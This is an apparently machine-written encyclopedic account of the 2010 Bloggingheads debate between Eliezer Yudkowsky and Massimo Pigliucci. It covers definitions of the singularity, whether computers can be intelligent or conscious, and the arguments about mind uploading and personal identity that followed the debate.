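# The 2010 Bloggingheads.tv debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Massimo Pigliucci on the singularity

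## What was the debate, and how was it received?

"The Great Singularity Debate" is a video conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on artificial intelligence, and Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science who began as a biologist. The discussion site Bloggingheads.tv published it in May 2010, in its Saturday series on science. The singularity is a supposed future break in history caused by technology, usually by machines more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky thought such machines were possible and could improve themselves far beyond human level. Pigliucci doubted it. Much of the conversation was about the more basic question of whether a computer can have a mind at all.

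### The site and the speakers

The journalists Robert Wright and Mickey Kaus started Bloggingheads in November 2005. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2007) explained in *From blogger to blogginghead* that two speakers talked by telephone while each stared into a computer camera, and viewers watched them discuss a topic the pair had chosen for an hour. The Saturday episodes, called "Science Saturday", covered science and usually featured the writers John Horgan and George Johnson. The series ran until December 2011.

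Zimmer had left Bloggingheads.tv by the time of the debate. He explained why in *Bloggingheads and the Old Challenges of New Tools* (2009). The site had devoted a Saturday to a talk with Paul Nelson, a creationist, and nobody challenged him about a 6,000-year-old Earth. Within weeks, it ran a friendly conversation with Michael Behe, a proponent of intelligent design. Zimmer wanted every participant in a science forum to rely on peer-reviewed work directly relevant to the subject. The physicist Sean Carroll and the science bloggers Phil Plait and PZ Myers also left. The Saturday series had therefore already been through a dispute over which ideas deserve a scientific hearing when it featured the singularity about eight months later. The singularity had little peer-reviewed work behind it in 2010 and would probably have had trouble meeting Zimmer's standard.

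Pigliucci specialised in disputes like this one over what counts as science. He held doctorates in genetics, botany and the philosophy of science, had been a professor of ecology and evolution, and had debated creationists in public many times. When he appeared on New York public radio on 2 June 2010, WNYC described him in *Massimo Pigliucci appears in the following* as a professor at Lehman College and the author of *Nonsense on Stilts*, a book on how to tell science from bunk. He also wrote the blog Rationally Speaking and co-hosted a podcast of the same name.

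Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was trying to work out how to design a machine that could rewrite itself and still keep its original goals. He had also written many essays on rationality, many of them for the group blog LessWrong, and was working on a book drawn from them. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson had debated the singularity at length in blog posts. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the main topics, among them how likely a sudden takeoff in machine intelligence was and whether one could build a mind by emulating a whole brain.

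Yudkowsky had already appeared on Bloggingheads in 2008, when Horgan interviewed him. Horgan later admitted in the Scientific American article *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that "it didn't go well". Yudkowsky also recorded a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

A transcript of the debate with Pigliucci appeared almost three years afterward. In January 2013, MIRI's *New Transcript* credited it to two volunteers, Ethan Dickinson and Patrick Stevens. The institute retitled the conversation to describe its subject as "the Intelligence Explosion", Yudkowsky's preferred sense of the singularity. When Dickinson and two other volunteers finished the Aaronson transcript that May, MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) also referred readers to the Pigliucci one.

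### How Pigliucci came to the subject

Pigliucci came to the subject through the question of ageing. By July 2009 he had published a post on Science 2.0 against transhumanism, which he described as a futurist philosophy that aims to transform the human species through biotechnology. He was responding to Kyle Munkittrick, a transhumanist writer who had called ageing a horror and argued that anyone who objects to technology that fights it ought, by the same logic, to refuse all medical care after the age of 30. Pigliucci called this a false dichotomy, since people can accept some technologies and reject others. He also worried about overpopulation on a finite planet. Munkittrick had imagined people living to 150 and spending their last fifty years in old age, and Pigliucci found the prospect of those fifty years ghastly. He thought living forever would become unbearable once there was nothing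 new left to do.

The post does not discuss thinking machines. The only computers in it are the MacBook, iPhone and Kindle that Pigliucci mentions to show he is not against gadgets. Munkittrick (2009) replied on 21 July in *Is Anti-Aging a Moral Good, continued*, quoting the opening objection, labelling its claims with letters and answering them in turn.

The quarrel then moved to Bloggingheads, where Pigliucci had one conversation about transhumanism before the one with Yudkowsky. Between the two, his interest seems to have shifted from life extension to artificial intelligence. In October 2009 he attacked the philosopher David Chalmers, who took the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, and this brought him close to Yudkowsky's own subject.

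### Three meanings of "singularity"

Yudkowsky opened the debate with three definitions of "singularity". They were presumably the ones in his 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, which divides ideas about the singularity into accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The essay gives a modest claim and a bold claim for each.

Accelerating change is the version most people have heard of, through the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The idea is that technology helps produce more technology, so the coming decades should bring more change than past ones did, and people who judge by their own lifetimes will underestimate it. The bold claim is that the curves are also smooth, typically exponential, so one can estimate when a given invention will arrive. Kurzweil put the singularity at about 2045 and defined it as a period of technological change so fast and deep that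 it transforms human life irreversibly. Pigliucci (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, replied that there have already been several singularities by that definition.

The event horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who in 1983 compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. The modest claim is that a world with smarter minds in it will be strange in a way that a world with better gadgets is not. The bold one is that nobody can predict it at all. To know where a chess computer will move, you would have to play chess as well as it does, and the same should hold for anything else a superior mind decides. (Vinge did feel able to predict the date. In 1993 he wrote that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.)

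The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky defended this version of the singularity. The idea is that if the technology humans make can produce a better intelligence, that intelligence will be better at designing minds, so it will make a better successor, and so on. In the bold form of the argument, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process far surpasses human intelligence before it reaches physical limits.

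The essay separates the three versions because their modest claims can all be true together, while their bold claims contradict each other. Nobody can use a smooth curve to predict what the world will look like in 2099 if unpredictable minds take over halfway along it. Pigliucci never thought much of the distinction. In the comments under the 2011 post, he wrote that he could not see how there could be an intelligence explosion without accelerating change. In one sense that is obviously right, since an explosion is an acceleration once it has begun. But it could follow decades of slow and patchy progress, so refuting Kurzweil's graphs would not rule it out. In his last comment on the three versions in that thread, Pigliucci wrote that they "all seem nuts to me, albeit for slightly different reasons".

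### From intelligence to consciousness

The sources for the rest of the discussion are viewers who wrote about the video on Less Wrong that May and Pigliucci, who commented a year later. They give the order of the main topics and the gist of the arguments but seldom quote the speakers.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, regardless of what it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and the wish for it to stop. If functionalism is true, the same mind could run on neurons or silicon, as long as the right organisation is kept. This further claim is called substrate independence. Mind uploading builds on it, in the hope that a person's mind will run on a computer if the organisation of their brain is copied into it.

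After discussing definitions, Yudkowsky and Pigliucci debated whether a machine could be intelligent in the full sense or could only simulate intelligence. Yudkowsky argued that the word "intelligence" means the ability to solve problems over a sufficiently broad range of subjects, so a machine that can do this is not faking anything. Pigliucci replied that such a machine might simulate intelligence without having any.

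Pigliucci therefore had to say what the simulation would lack. By one viewer's account, he moved the conversation from intelligence to consciousness quite early. He argued, roughly, that the only intelligence anyone knows of belongs to humans and, to a lesser extent, some other animals, and that in them it comes together with consciousness. Since nobody knows how living brains are conscious, he reasoned, nobody can say that a computer copying what the brain does would be conscious too. He kept returning to an analogy with photosynthesis, and he suggested that a mind might need carbon chemistry. Yudkowsky thought it very likely that a brain simulated in another material would be conscious, and Pigliucci thought it very unlikely.

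Pigliucci also raised the possibility that an intelligent machine would examine its own goals and decide to change them. One viewer took this to imply a ghost in the machine, a spirit inspecting the program from outside. The two also seem to have discussed mind uploading. When a reader later called Pigliucci's arguments in the debate incoherent, he replied that it was the idea of uploading a mind that he found incoherent, "at least as presented".

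The debate's turn to consciousness matters more for uploading than for the intelligence explosion. Good's loop depends only on ability, so a machine that designed better machines would still leave human intelligence behind even if it felt nothing. But few people would want to be copied into a computer if the copy would not be conscious, so Pigliucci's question is the right one to ask about uploading. As a Less Wrong reader pointed out at the time, you can test intelligence by setting problems, whereas a test for consciousness would probably have to wait for a working theory of it.

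### Who did well

The debate drew little attention, even among Yudkowsky's supporters. Less Wrong readers had usually pointed out his Bloggingheads appearances, but the person who brought up this one had not seen anyone else mention it. Having no better place for the news, they posted it under a question about whether Yudkowsky, who had been silent on the site for a month, was alive and well.

The comments that followed were mostly critical of Pigliucci. One commenter found the conversation entertaining but not enlightening because the two men talked past each other, with Pigliucci repeatedly conflating intelligence with consciousness and Yudkowsky repeatedly explaining why the photosynthesis analogy fails for intelligence. This commenter partly blamed Yudkowsky for not making Pigliucci say which he meant, and granted that the analogy at least made sense for consciousness. Another thought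 Pigliucci's views so confused that the video was painful to watch, and a third, who usually found him an interesting thinker, was startled by the talk of carbon atoms.

The reader who had posted the news was more pleased than the others. This reader thought Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence was the reasonable one, but welcomed the debate mainly because it brought the older sceptics' movement into contact with the transhumanists around Less Wrong, two groups that seldom met. The reader also noted that Pigliucci had seemed to enjoy himself, and hoped Yudkowsky would later talk with Richard Dawkins, Michael Shermer and other well-known sceptics.

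In April 2011, after Pigliucci had called Kurzweil a crank, several of his readers complained that he had picked the easiest target and should address Yudkowsky's version of the singularity instead. Pigliucci replied that he "wasn't impressed by him either" and offered the video of the debate as proof. Ian Pollock, a reader who said he usually agreed with Pigliucci, thought Pigliucci had won rhetorically but had hardly engaged with Yudkowsky's position. Pollock said Pigliucci had spent most of the debate arguing against functionalism and "stubbornly conflating" intelligence with consciousness in the sense of qualia, the felt qualities of experience. He told Pigliucci that it "seemed like you didn't get it at all". Another reader quoted that line and said he had felt the same way about Yudkowsky.

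Pollock then wrote that he had perhaps been too harsh, and that Yudkowsky had certainly not got his ideas across. He was annoyed that the two debaters "barely talked about the singularity itself" and played "burden-of-proof hot potato" instead.

These few reactions come nearly all from the two speakers' blogs, and they leave out viewers who watched without commenting. A Less Wrong reader who finds Pigliucci confused, or a Pigliucci reader who finds Yudkowsky obtuse, tells us little beyond which side that reader was on. Criticism of a commenter's own side deserves more weight. One Less Wrong commenter faulted Yudkowsky for letting the confusion run on, and Pollock, a regular admirer of Pigliucci, accused Pigliucci of causing it. Pollock was hardly neutral, since functionalism seemed "crashingly obvious" to him, but he and the Less Wrong commenter put the breakdown in the same place, though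 they wrote a year apart and on different sites.

Pollock suggested that the two meet again, agree on a rough definition of intelligence, and have Pigliucci grant functionalism for the sake of argument so that he could criticise the singularity itself. Pigliucci liked the idea of agreeing on a definition. The missing definition, he wrote, was "the big elephant in the uploading room", which the other side mentions at the start and then ignores. He showed no interest in granting functionalism. Pollock thought the alternatives to functionalism amounted to either dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from matter, or something much like a belief in zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but feel nothing. Pigliucci replied that the dualists were the people who thought a mind could be removed from its brain.

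## Can a computer think and feel, or only simulate it?

Throughout the debate, Pigliucci compared simulating a mind to simulating photosynthesis. He pointed out that biologists know the chemistry and logic of photosynthesis and that a programmer can put both into a computer, but "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar", because making sugar requires particular chemicals that behave in particular ways. He used the comparison against both thinking machines and feeling machines, though it is a poor argument against the first and a more serious one against the second.

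### Intelligence

Yudkowsky defined intelligence by what a system can do. One way to check this against the photosynthesis comparison is to look at what each process produces. A simulated leaf produces only a description of the substance a real leaf makes, but a computer simulating a clerk who adds two and two produces four, just as the clerk would.

Pollock raised the example of a simulated sum with Pigliucci in 2011, along with a simulated plan for catching an antelope and a simulated poem. Pigliucci answered that none of these is a physical process. A sum is a mathematical operation, which a physical process can carry out. That is true, but it supports Pollock's argument about intelligence. Plans, poems and proofs are not substances either, so a machine that produces them produces real ones.

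The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a much harder case than two and two. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Further computer checks, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed it. Nobody had to settle what goes on inside Claude first, because the checker treats a line the same way whoever or whatever wrote it, and a merely simulated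 proof could not pass. A sceptic can still say that Claude only simulated doing mathematics, but in that case simulated mathematics answered a question that had defeated mathematicians for 167 years, and "simulated" no longer implies any lack of ability.

Alpöge deserves part of the credit. He guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A single theorem, however hard, does not show the breadth that Yudkowsky's definition requires. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, played real chess but could do nothing else. Claude fits the definition better because it also writes software, translates and answers questions on most subjects.

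Pigliucci once counted AI's poor record, which he called an "abysmal failure" in 2011, as evidence for his side. In July 2013 he wrote in *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories* (Pigliucci, 2013) that AI's failure since 1980 supported the philosopher John Searle, who denies that running a program is enough for understanding. He also treated two successes, Deep Blue and IBM's question-answering system Watson, as "even more proof that Searle was right", because they shuffled symbols quickly without grasping what the symbols meant. If failures and successes both confirm a view, neither tests it much. But he also predicted that a computer would eventually pass Turing's test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and said this would show only that one can simulate a person's outward behaviour. So the progress of AI since then does not refute what he believed about consciousness.

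### The case against conscious machines

The photosynthesis comparison shows that simulating a process does not always reproduce it. Pigliucci needed further reasons to think that this is true of consciousness. He took qualia to be physical sensations and could not see what it would mean to "simulate" one. He also pointed out that every conscious being we know of is biological.

Pigliucci also argued from chemistry. People have speculated about life based on silicon instead of carbon, but silicon has a much more limited chemistry. He thought it far from obvious that silicon life or silicon minds could exist, though he did not conclude that they were impossible. He therefore wanted evidence from anyone who says that a brain's organisation matters and its material does not. His position is close to what Searle calls biological naturalism, the view that consciousness is a physical product of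 living brains and may depend on their particular biology.

Pigliucci was careful about how far this went. He told Pollock that he had not said, "nor will I ever say", that non-biological consciousness is impossible. He could even conceive of someone making things that work like proteins and are not proteins. What he rejected was the idea that any material would do as long as it kept the right logical relations. You need a suitable board to play chess, he said, physical or virtual, and plenty of surfaces are not suitable. (This was an odd example for him to choose, since a game on a virtual board is a real game of chess.)

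These reasons justify doubt, but not the conclusion that conscious simulations are "very unlikely", which is how viewers reported Pigliucci's opinion in the debate. In 1900 every known being that could prove a theorem was biological too, but only because nobody had yet built a machine that could. The chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter only if consciousness depends on them, and nobody knows whether it does. Silicon is a poor material for proteins, but a chip in an artificial brain would not have to be a protein, just as an artificial heart does not have to be muscle to pump blood.

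### Zombies and quasi-zombies

Yudkowsky had already set out his reasons for tying consciousness to what a brain does in his 2008 essay *Zombies! Zombies?*. The essay is about a famous argument that consciousness is something more than atoms. The argument starts with an imagined world that is physically identical to ours but populated by zombies, who have the same internal narrative as we do but no inner listener to hear it. If such a world is possible, the argument goes, then a complete list of the physical facts leaves consciousness out.

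Yudkowsky objected that philosophers in the zombie world would write the same papers about the inner listener as our philosophers do. The listener would then not help cause the papers, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the ones in our world were true. He thought it far more likely that consciousness is one of the physical causes of our talk about consciousness.

The essay does not by itself refute Pigliucci, because he also rejected philosophical zombies and a computer is not physically identical to a brain. In 2011, a reader of his blog tried to extend the argument to simulated brains. The reader argued that if a simulated brain says "I think therefore I am", as a human brain would, but is not conscious, then whatever it lacks cannot be what makes a human brain say those words.

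This doesn't quite follow, because two different causes can have the same effect. Pain might make a person cry out while a voltage makes the machine do so. But a detailed simulation copies the steps that lead to the cry as well as the cry itself. For everything pain does in the brain, some state of the machine does the corresponding thing. Pigliucci has to hold that this state plays the whole role of pain without being painful, which is coherent but needs some defence.

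Pollock had already made a similar argument in the same thread, in five steps:

1. A computer can in principle simulate any physical process, unless dualism is true.
2. That includes human beings.
3. The simulation could react to the real world in real time and move a physical body.
4. It would claim to have qualia.
5. If it has none, it is a "quasi-zombie", which plausibly claims to feel things, does not feel them, and runs on something other than biology.

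Pollock added "quasi" because a quasi-zombie, unlike an ordinary zombie, differs physically from a person. Pigliucci replied, "Nice try, but no cigar", and repeated that simulating a physical process is not the same as having it. Pollock had argued that anyone who insists on this difference must accept that quasi-zombies are possible, not that the difference doesn't exist. Pigliucci's reply comes close to accepting that they are possible. He could have avoided this conclusion by denying that a computer can simulate a human being, but he did not try this until 2013.

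### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

Another reader, Matt Sigl, brought up David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument. Chalmers is an unusual ally for Yudkowsky, since he thinks zombies are conceivable and accepts a kind of dualism. But he also thinks the laws of nature tie consciousness to organisation. Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, states the principle that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kind of experiences, whatever its material. Two systems share an organisation if they can be divided into parts whose inputs, outputs and internal states depend on one another in the same way.

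Chalmers defends this view with a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces your neurons, one at a time, with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, until only chips remain. You would therefore behave as before and say at every stage that nothing had changed. If your consciousness vanished at one step, replacing a single neuron would have taken you from a full mental life to none. If it faded gradually, you would at some point see colours only faintly while sincerely reporting that they were as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe, so he concludes that your experience would stay the same.

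Pigliucci guessed that something would go badly wrong fairly early and the patient would die. He wrote that nobody could rule this out "other than experimentally", so the argument proved "precisely nothing". If the replacements contained real proteins and released real neuropeptides, the operation would work, but it would only be doing what the body already does.

Pollock objected that neurons do not check whether the signals they receive come from other neurons. He also argued that thought experiments can establish physical facts, citing Galileo, who showed that heavy and light bodies fall equally fast by imagining two of them tied together. Pigliucci answered that Galileo had exposed a fault in the logic of Aristotle's physics, and that somebody still had to do the actual experiment.

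A patient who dies falls outside the argument, because Chalmers stipulates that the chips do everything the neurons did. But Pigliucci was right to ask whether such chips could exist. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, a post that appeared on Less Wrong more than a decade after the debate, describes the engineering problems. Neurons communicate through chemicals as well as electrical pulses, so a chip would need detectors all over its surface for each kind of neurotransmitter. It would also have to make and release neurotransmitters, presumably by recycling the ones that arrive. The designer may find that only a real neuron can do all of this.

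A successful operation would not settle the matter either. The same post cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that Chalmers has an "audience problem". The people Chalmers needs to persuade already doubt that a brain of silicon chips would be conscious, so they have no reason to believe a patient who says that everything feels normal. This is also a problem for Pigliucci, who asked for an experiment but thought that behaving like a person proves nothing about consciousness. Even if he saw that the patient had survived the operation, he could not tell whether the patient's qualia had faded.

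### Pigliucci's posts on computation

In the summer of 2013, while preparing a chapter on mind uploading, Pigliucci wrote two posts against the computational theory of mind, the view that mental processes are computations. The July post relied on Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, he looks up which symbols to pass back, and he seems to them to know the language. Searle concluded that computers only follow rules about the shapes of symbols, and that following such rules does not give you the symbols' meaning. Pigliucci agreed, writing that "you don't get semantics out of simple syntax, period".

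Two years earlier he had been much less sure. When Pollock asked why he accepted the Chinese room but not fading qualia, he said that the Chinese room only exposes problems in a way of thinking, and that whether the room is conscious is a matter for evidence. That was the better position because, as a commenter on the July post pointed out, you could equally imagine a room full of unconscious single cells passing electrical impulses to one another, which would be a brain. *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) defends the general form of this reply, the "goose-gander" thesis that every objection to experience in machines is equally a problem for experience in humans.

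The August post was about the Church–Turing thesis. According to the thesis, a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer, can do any calculation a person could do by following rules mechanically. Pigliucci, drawing on the philosopher Jack Copeland, complained that well-known philosophers had wrongly taken it to mean that a computer can simulate any physical system, brains included. The thesis does not imply that, and logicians can describe "hypercomputers", which would compute things no Turing machine can.

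He was right about the thesis. But commenters replied that nobody knows how to build a hypercomputer, and that a computer can simulate every known law of physics as precisely as anyone likes. A brain that no computer could simulate would have to use physics that no experiment has yet detected. So Pollock's assumption that a computer could simulate a human being has not been proved, but it is fairly safe. Pigliucci's main argument did not need the assumption to be false, since even a perfect simulation of a leaf would not make sugar.

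The August post also considered the problem that a bucket of water contains so many microscopic events that, with a suitable code, one could read them as the steps of any program, at least for a while. A commenter called Ian, presumably Pollock, had raised the same worry under the July post, using the sand grains of the Sahara. If the mind is a computation, and whether something computes depends on how we interpret it, then the desert should be having countless brief experiences at every moment. Ian found this disconcerting, though not fatal to his own view. Another commenter thought the interpreter was really doing the computing, and Pigliucci saw no good reason to believe the bucket story. Chalmers's principle also gives functionalists an answer. It requires the parts of a system to depend on one another in the right way, so they must respond correctly when the inputs change, and sand grains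 would not.

Later in 2013, one of the commenters answered the photosynthesis comparison in a separate blog post. The commenter argued that the brain's job is to process information, which is not a physical product. A novel is the same novel in paperback or as an audiobook, and a simulated calculator is a calculator. Pigliucci had responded to an earlier version of this argument as if the commenter were denying that brains make chemicals. The commenter agreed that they do, but thought an electronic replacement could do whatever the chemicals do in processing information.

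This reply is again the stronger argument about intelligence, but on consciousness it has the same weakness as Pigliucci's comparison, because each rests on an assumption about what kind of thing consciousness is. If consciousness is an aspect of computation, simulating it produces it, just as simulating addition produces a real sum. If it is a particular physical process, simulating it does not produce it, just as simulating photosynthesis produces no sugar.

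The philosopher John Danaher discussed Pigliucci's 2014 chapter, a response to Chalmers, in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Danaher explained that Chalmers saw no reason why a functional isomorph of the brain (a system that reproduces all its relevant functional relations in another material) would not be conscious, unless biological material has a magic property that confers consciousness. Pigliucci thought it unlikely that uploads would be conscious, and part of his case was a broader critique of the computational theory. But even if thinking is something other than symbol manipulation, a copy of the brain's causal organisation might still be conscious. The word "magic" is unfair to Pigliucci, because a material can matter for ordinary reasons, which is why, as the philosopher Rosa Cao has put it, you cannot make a bicycle chain out of Swiss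 cheese.

### The question in 2025 and 2026

In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel wrote that most scientists and philosophers of mind accept that consciousness could exist in more than one kind of material, which he calls "substrate flexibility". Pigliucci could accept this too, since he never ruled out non-biological minds. He objects to computational functionalism, the stronger view that running the right program is enough for consciousness.

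That view has prominent opponents. The neuroscientist Anil Seth's 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms. The philosopher Ned Block made a related case in *Ned Block on Whether Consciousness Requires Biology*, a 2026 episode of Sean Carroll's Mindscape podcast. But *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, by Bradford Saad, argues that most proposed links between consciousness and biology leave open whether machines could be conscious. He thinks the decisive link would be that the laws of nature allow consciousness only in things with biological states, but Pigliucci's arguments do not establish anything that strong.

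Today's language models raise a problem that the debate did not cover. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can talk fluently about feelings whether or not they have any. Schwitzgebel's 2026 draft book, *AI and Consciousness*, devotes a chapter to this "mimicry argument". Yudkowsky's reasoning about zombies does little to show that such a model is conscious, because it depends on why a system talks about consciousness. A simulated brain would do so for the same reasons as the original brain, whereas a language model might do so only because it learned from people who did.

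Computational functionalism has also lost some support on Less Wrong. One contributor, who wrote the post on neuron-replacing chips, used to take it more or less for granted but reports going from about 80% confidence in it to about 30%. An earlier post in the series, *Is the mind a program?*, argues that the brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Computers separate the two so that different machines can run the same program, but a brain never has to run another brain's mind. Evolution also tends to patch whatever is already there. ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, also affects the firing of neurons in several ways, so a simulation that leaves it out may go wrong.

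Commenters were not convinced. One pointed out that a loose wire can change what a laptop does, but nobody concludes from this that laptops don't run programs. Another thought it would be feasible to make a simulation that differed from the original person no more than that person does after a very bad night's sleep, and that this would be close enough for consciousness. The author replied that so many details might matter that at least one probably does. The author still thinks conscious AI is possible, because whatever produces consciousness may be useful and engineers may end up building it in. The author is more pessimistic about simplified simulations of human brains, and worries about a future full of copies that feel nothing but that everyone believes are conscious.

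## Would an uploaded person survive?

Even if an upload were conscious, it might be a different person with memories of someone else's life. In that case, uploading would leave you a successor but would not save you from dying.

### Three ways to upload Dave

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three methods of uploading and tests the arguments about survival on a hypothetical man called Dave. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze Dave's brain, slice it up and record the neurons and connections in each layer. They then load the record into a computer that simulates how neurons behave. The process destroys the brain and creates DigiDave, who remembers being Dave. In non-destructive uploading, a very fine scanner reads the brain without harming it, so DigiDave wakes up in the computer and BioDave wakes up in Dave's old body. In gradual uploading, technicians replace 1% of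 Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does the same job, until no biological brain tissue remains after 100 months.

Non-destructive uploading supports a pessimistic argument. BioDave seems to be Dave, with a right to Dave's house and friends, so DigiDave must be someone else. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, destroying BioDave's brain should not turn him into Dave. Destructive uploading would therefore kill Dave.

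The gradual case supports the opposite conclusion. Replacing 1% of Dave's brain should not end him, and neither should replacing the next 1%, so he should still be there after 100 months. If he can survive the replacement over 100 months, he should survive it over a few hours, then over a few seconds, and finally all at once, as in destructive uploading.

The two arguments cannot both be sound. Chalmers leans towards survival but would hesitate before a destructive upload. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation into a body made from new matter, and 31% thought that the person dies.

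### Yudkowsky's argument from physics

Yudkowsky thought physics could settle much of this. According to Pollock, he argued in the debate that particles of the same kind are indistinguishable, so in principle there could be indistinguishable copies of a person. He had given the full argument in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* in April 2008.

In quantum mechanics, if two helium atoms in a balloon swap places, the result is the same arrangement. The physical description includes "an atom here and an atom there", but nothing in it corresponds to "atom 1 here and atom 2 there". Most people picture the atoms as two tiny billiard balls, so they think the new arrangement only looks like the old one.

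Experiments can detect whether atoms have individual identities. Quantum mechanics gives each way that something can happen a number called an amplitude, and the probability is the square of the amplitude's size. Suppose two helium atoms collide and fly apart, one into a detector on the left and the other into a detector on the right. This can happen in two ways, depending on which atom goes where. If the detectors are placed symmetrically, both ways have the same amplitude, *a*. If each atom had its own identity, these would be two different outcomes, and their probabilities would add up to 2|*a*|². Because they are the same outcome, the amplitudes are added before squaring, and the probability is |*a* + *a*|², or 4|*a*|². The two detectors therefore fire together twice as often as they would if each atom had its own identity.

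So nobody stays the same person by keeping the same atoms. In *Timeless Identity*, from June 2008, Yudkowsky applied this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which a scanner on Earth destroys your body while recording it, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. Many people object that a better scanner could leave you unharmed on Earth, and then the person on Mars would obviously be a copy. Yudkowsky replied that there is no fact about which body has the "new" atoms, so "There is no copy; there are two originals." He had put it much the same way in *A view on cryonics*, a 2004 post to a transhumanist mailing list.

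Yudkowsky also had an argument that does not need quantum mechanics. He imagined a world physically identical to ours in which every consciousness jumps to a random new brain every five minutes. Nobody would mention it, because each brain would carry on with its own memories. As with zombies, he argued that something physical causes people to say they are the same person as yesterday, and that a swap that doesn't affect this cause changes nothing. He guessed that cause and effect links a person to their past, with each state of the brain's pattern producing the next. He concluded that people should sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. He thought fifty years in liquid nitrogen would change a person less than a night's sleep with forgotten dreams.

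The argument that atoms of the same kind are interchangeable works better for Parfit's replica than for an upload. The replica has the same kinds of particles in the same arrangement as the original, while DigiDave is a program running on chips. The case for his survival depends on Yudkowsky's other idea, that the right pattern of causes is enough, which does not come from quantum mechanics.

Pollock remembered Pigliucci's reply in the debate as "something about personal identity being a macroscopic phenomenon". Pollock thought this confused the world with our descriptions of it. He argued that there is only basic physics, and that if survival depended on our everyday idea of a person, you could survive a teleporter by changing your philosophy.

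I think Pigliucci had the better of this exchange.

 

Pigliucci can say, without contradicting physics, that a person has a path through the world that one can follow, as a coin does. Two coins from the same mint consist of indistinguishable particles, but they are still two coins, and you can keep track of which one is in your pocket without labelling its atoms. Yudkowsky said that two brains could become impossible to tell apart even in principle, but only if they matched to the last atom, and two living brains would stop matching almost at once.

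### Copies and twins

In the comments under his April 2011 post on Kurzweil, Pigliucci wrote that survival requires both psychological continuity, meaning that memories and character carry on, and spatiotemporal continuity, an unbroken path through space and time. A copy would have only psychological continuity.

A reader called Alexander asked Pigliucci to imagine trustworthy aliens who offer him a visit to their spaceship. They would kill him painlessly and reassemble him on board from different atoms of the same kind. Pigliucci said this sounded like "suicide followed by the creation of a copy of me". He compared the copy to an identical twin who shares all your mental states. In his view, you might take some comfort in the twin's survival but would still be dead.

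Chalmers uses the same example and agrees that his twin would not be him, so having the same organisation as someone is not enough to be that person. But DigiDave remembers Dave's wedding because Dave was there, whereas your twin's memories do not come from your experiences, however well they match. Alexander made roughly this point when he said that a copy is causally connected to the original, just as you are to the person you were yesterday. Pigliucci answered that only he could be spatiotemporally continuous with himself. That restates his criterion without explaining why spatiotemporal continuity matters more than the causal connection a copy has.

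Pigliucci asked Alexander whether he would volunteer for uploading if the original had to be shot. Alexander said yes, provided that the upload would be better off, and compared shooting the original to burning a book when another copy exists. Pigliucci found this deeply disturbing. A reader who believed in uploading agreed with Pigliucci, arguing that each copy of a conscious being is as aware as the last. That is a good reason not to shoot BioDave once he and DigiDave are both awake, but it does not settle whether Dave dies if his brain stops before DigiDave starts. The same reader thought he would not die in that case.

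The "two originals" view also has a logical problem. If BioDave and DigiDave are both strictly identical to Dave, they are identical to each other, yet one may be eating lunch while the other is not. Parfit gave up strict identity and said that what matters is a looser relation, which a person can have to two successors. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best answer to the non-destructive case, though he finds it awkward to decide which successor should own the house.

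### Pollock's four cases

Pollock tried to show that Pigliucci's criterion breaks down. He described four things he might do to Pigliucci, with apologies for the killing, and asked where Pigliucci would cease to exist:

1. Replace his atoms one by one while he is awake.
2. Kill him, replace all his atoms and resuscitate him.
3. Kill him, take the body to Idaho and resuscitate him there.
4. Kill him, replace all his atoms, take the new body to Idaho and resuscitate him there.

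The first already happens slowly to everyone. Pollock argued that if the second or third ended a person's existence, doctors would not be saving anyone by resuscitating them. The fourth only combines the others, and it is close to teleportation.

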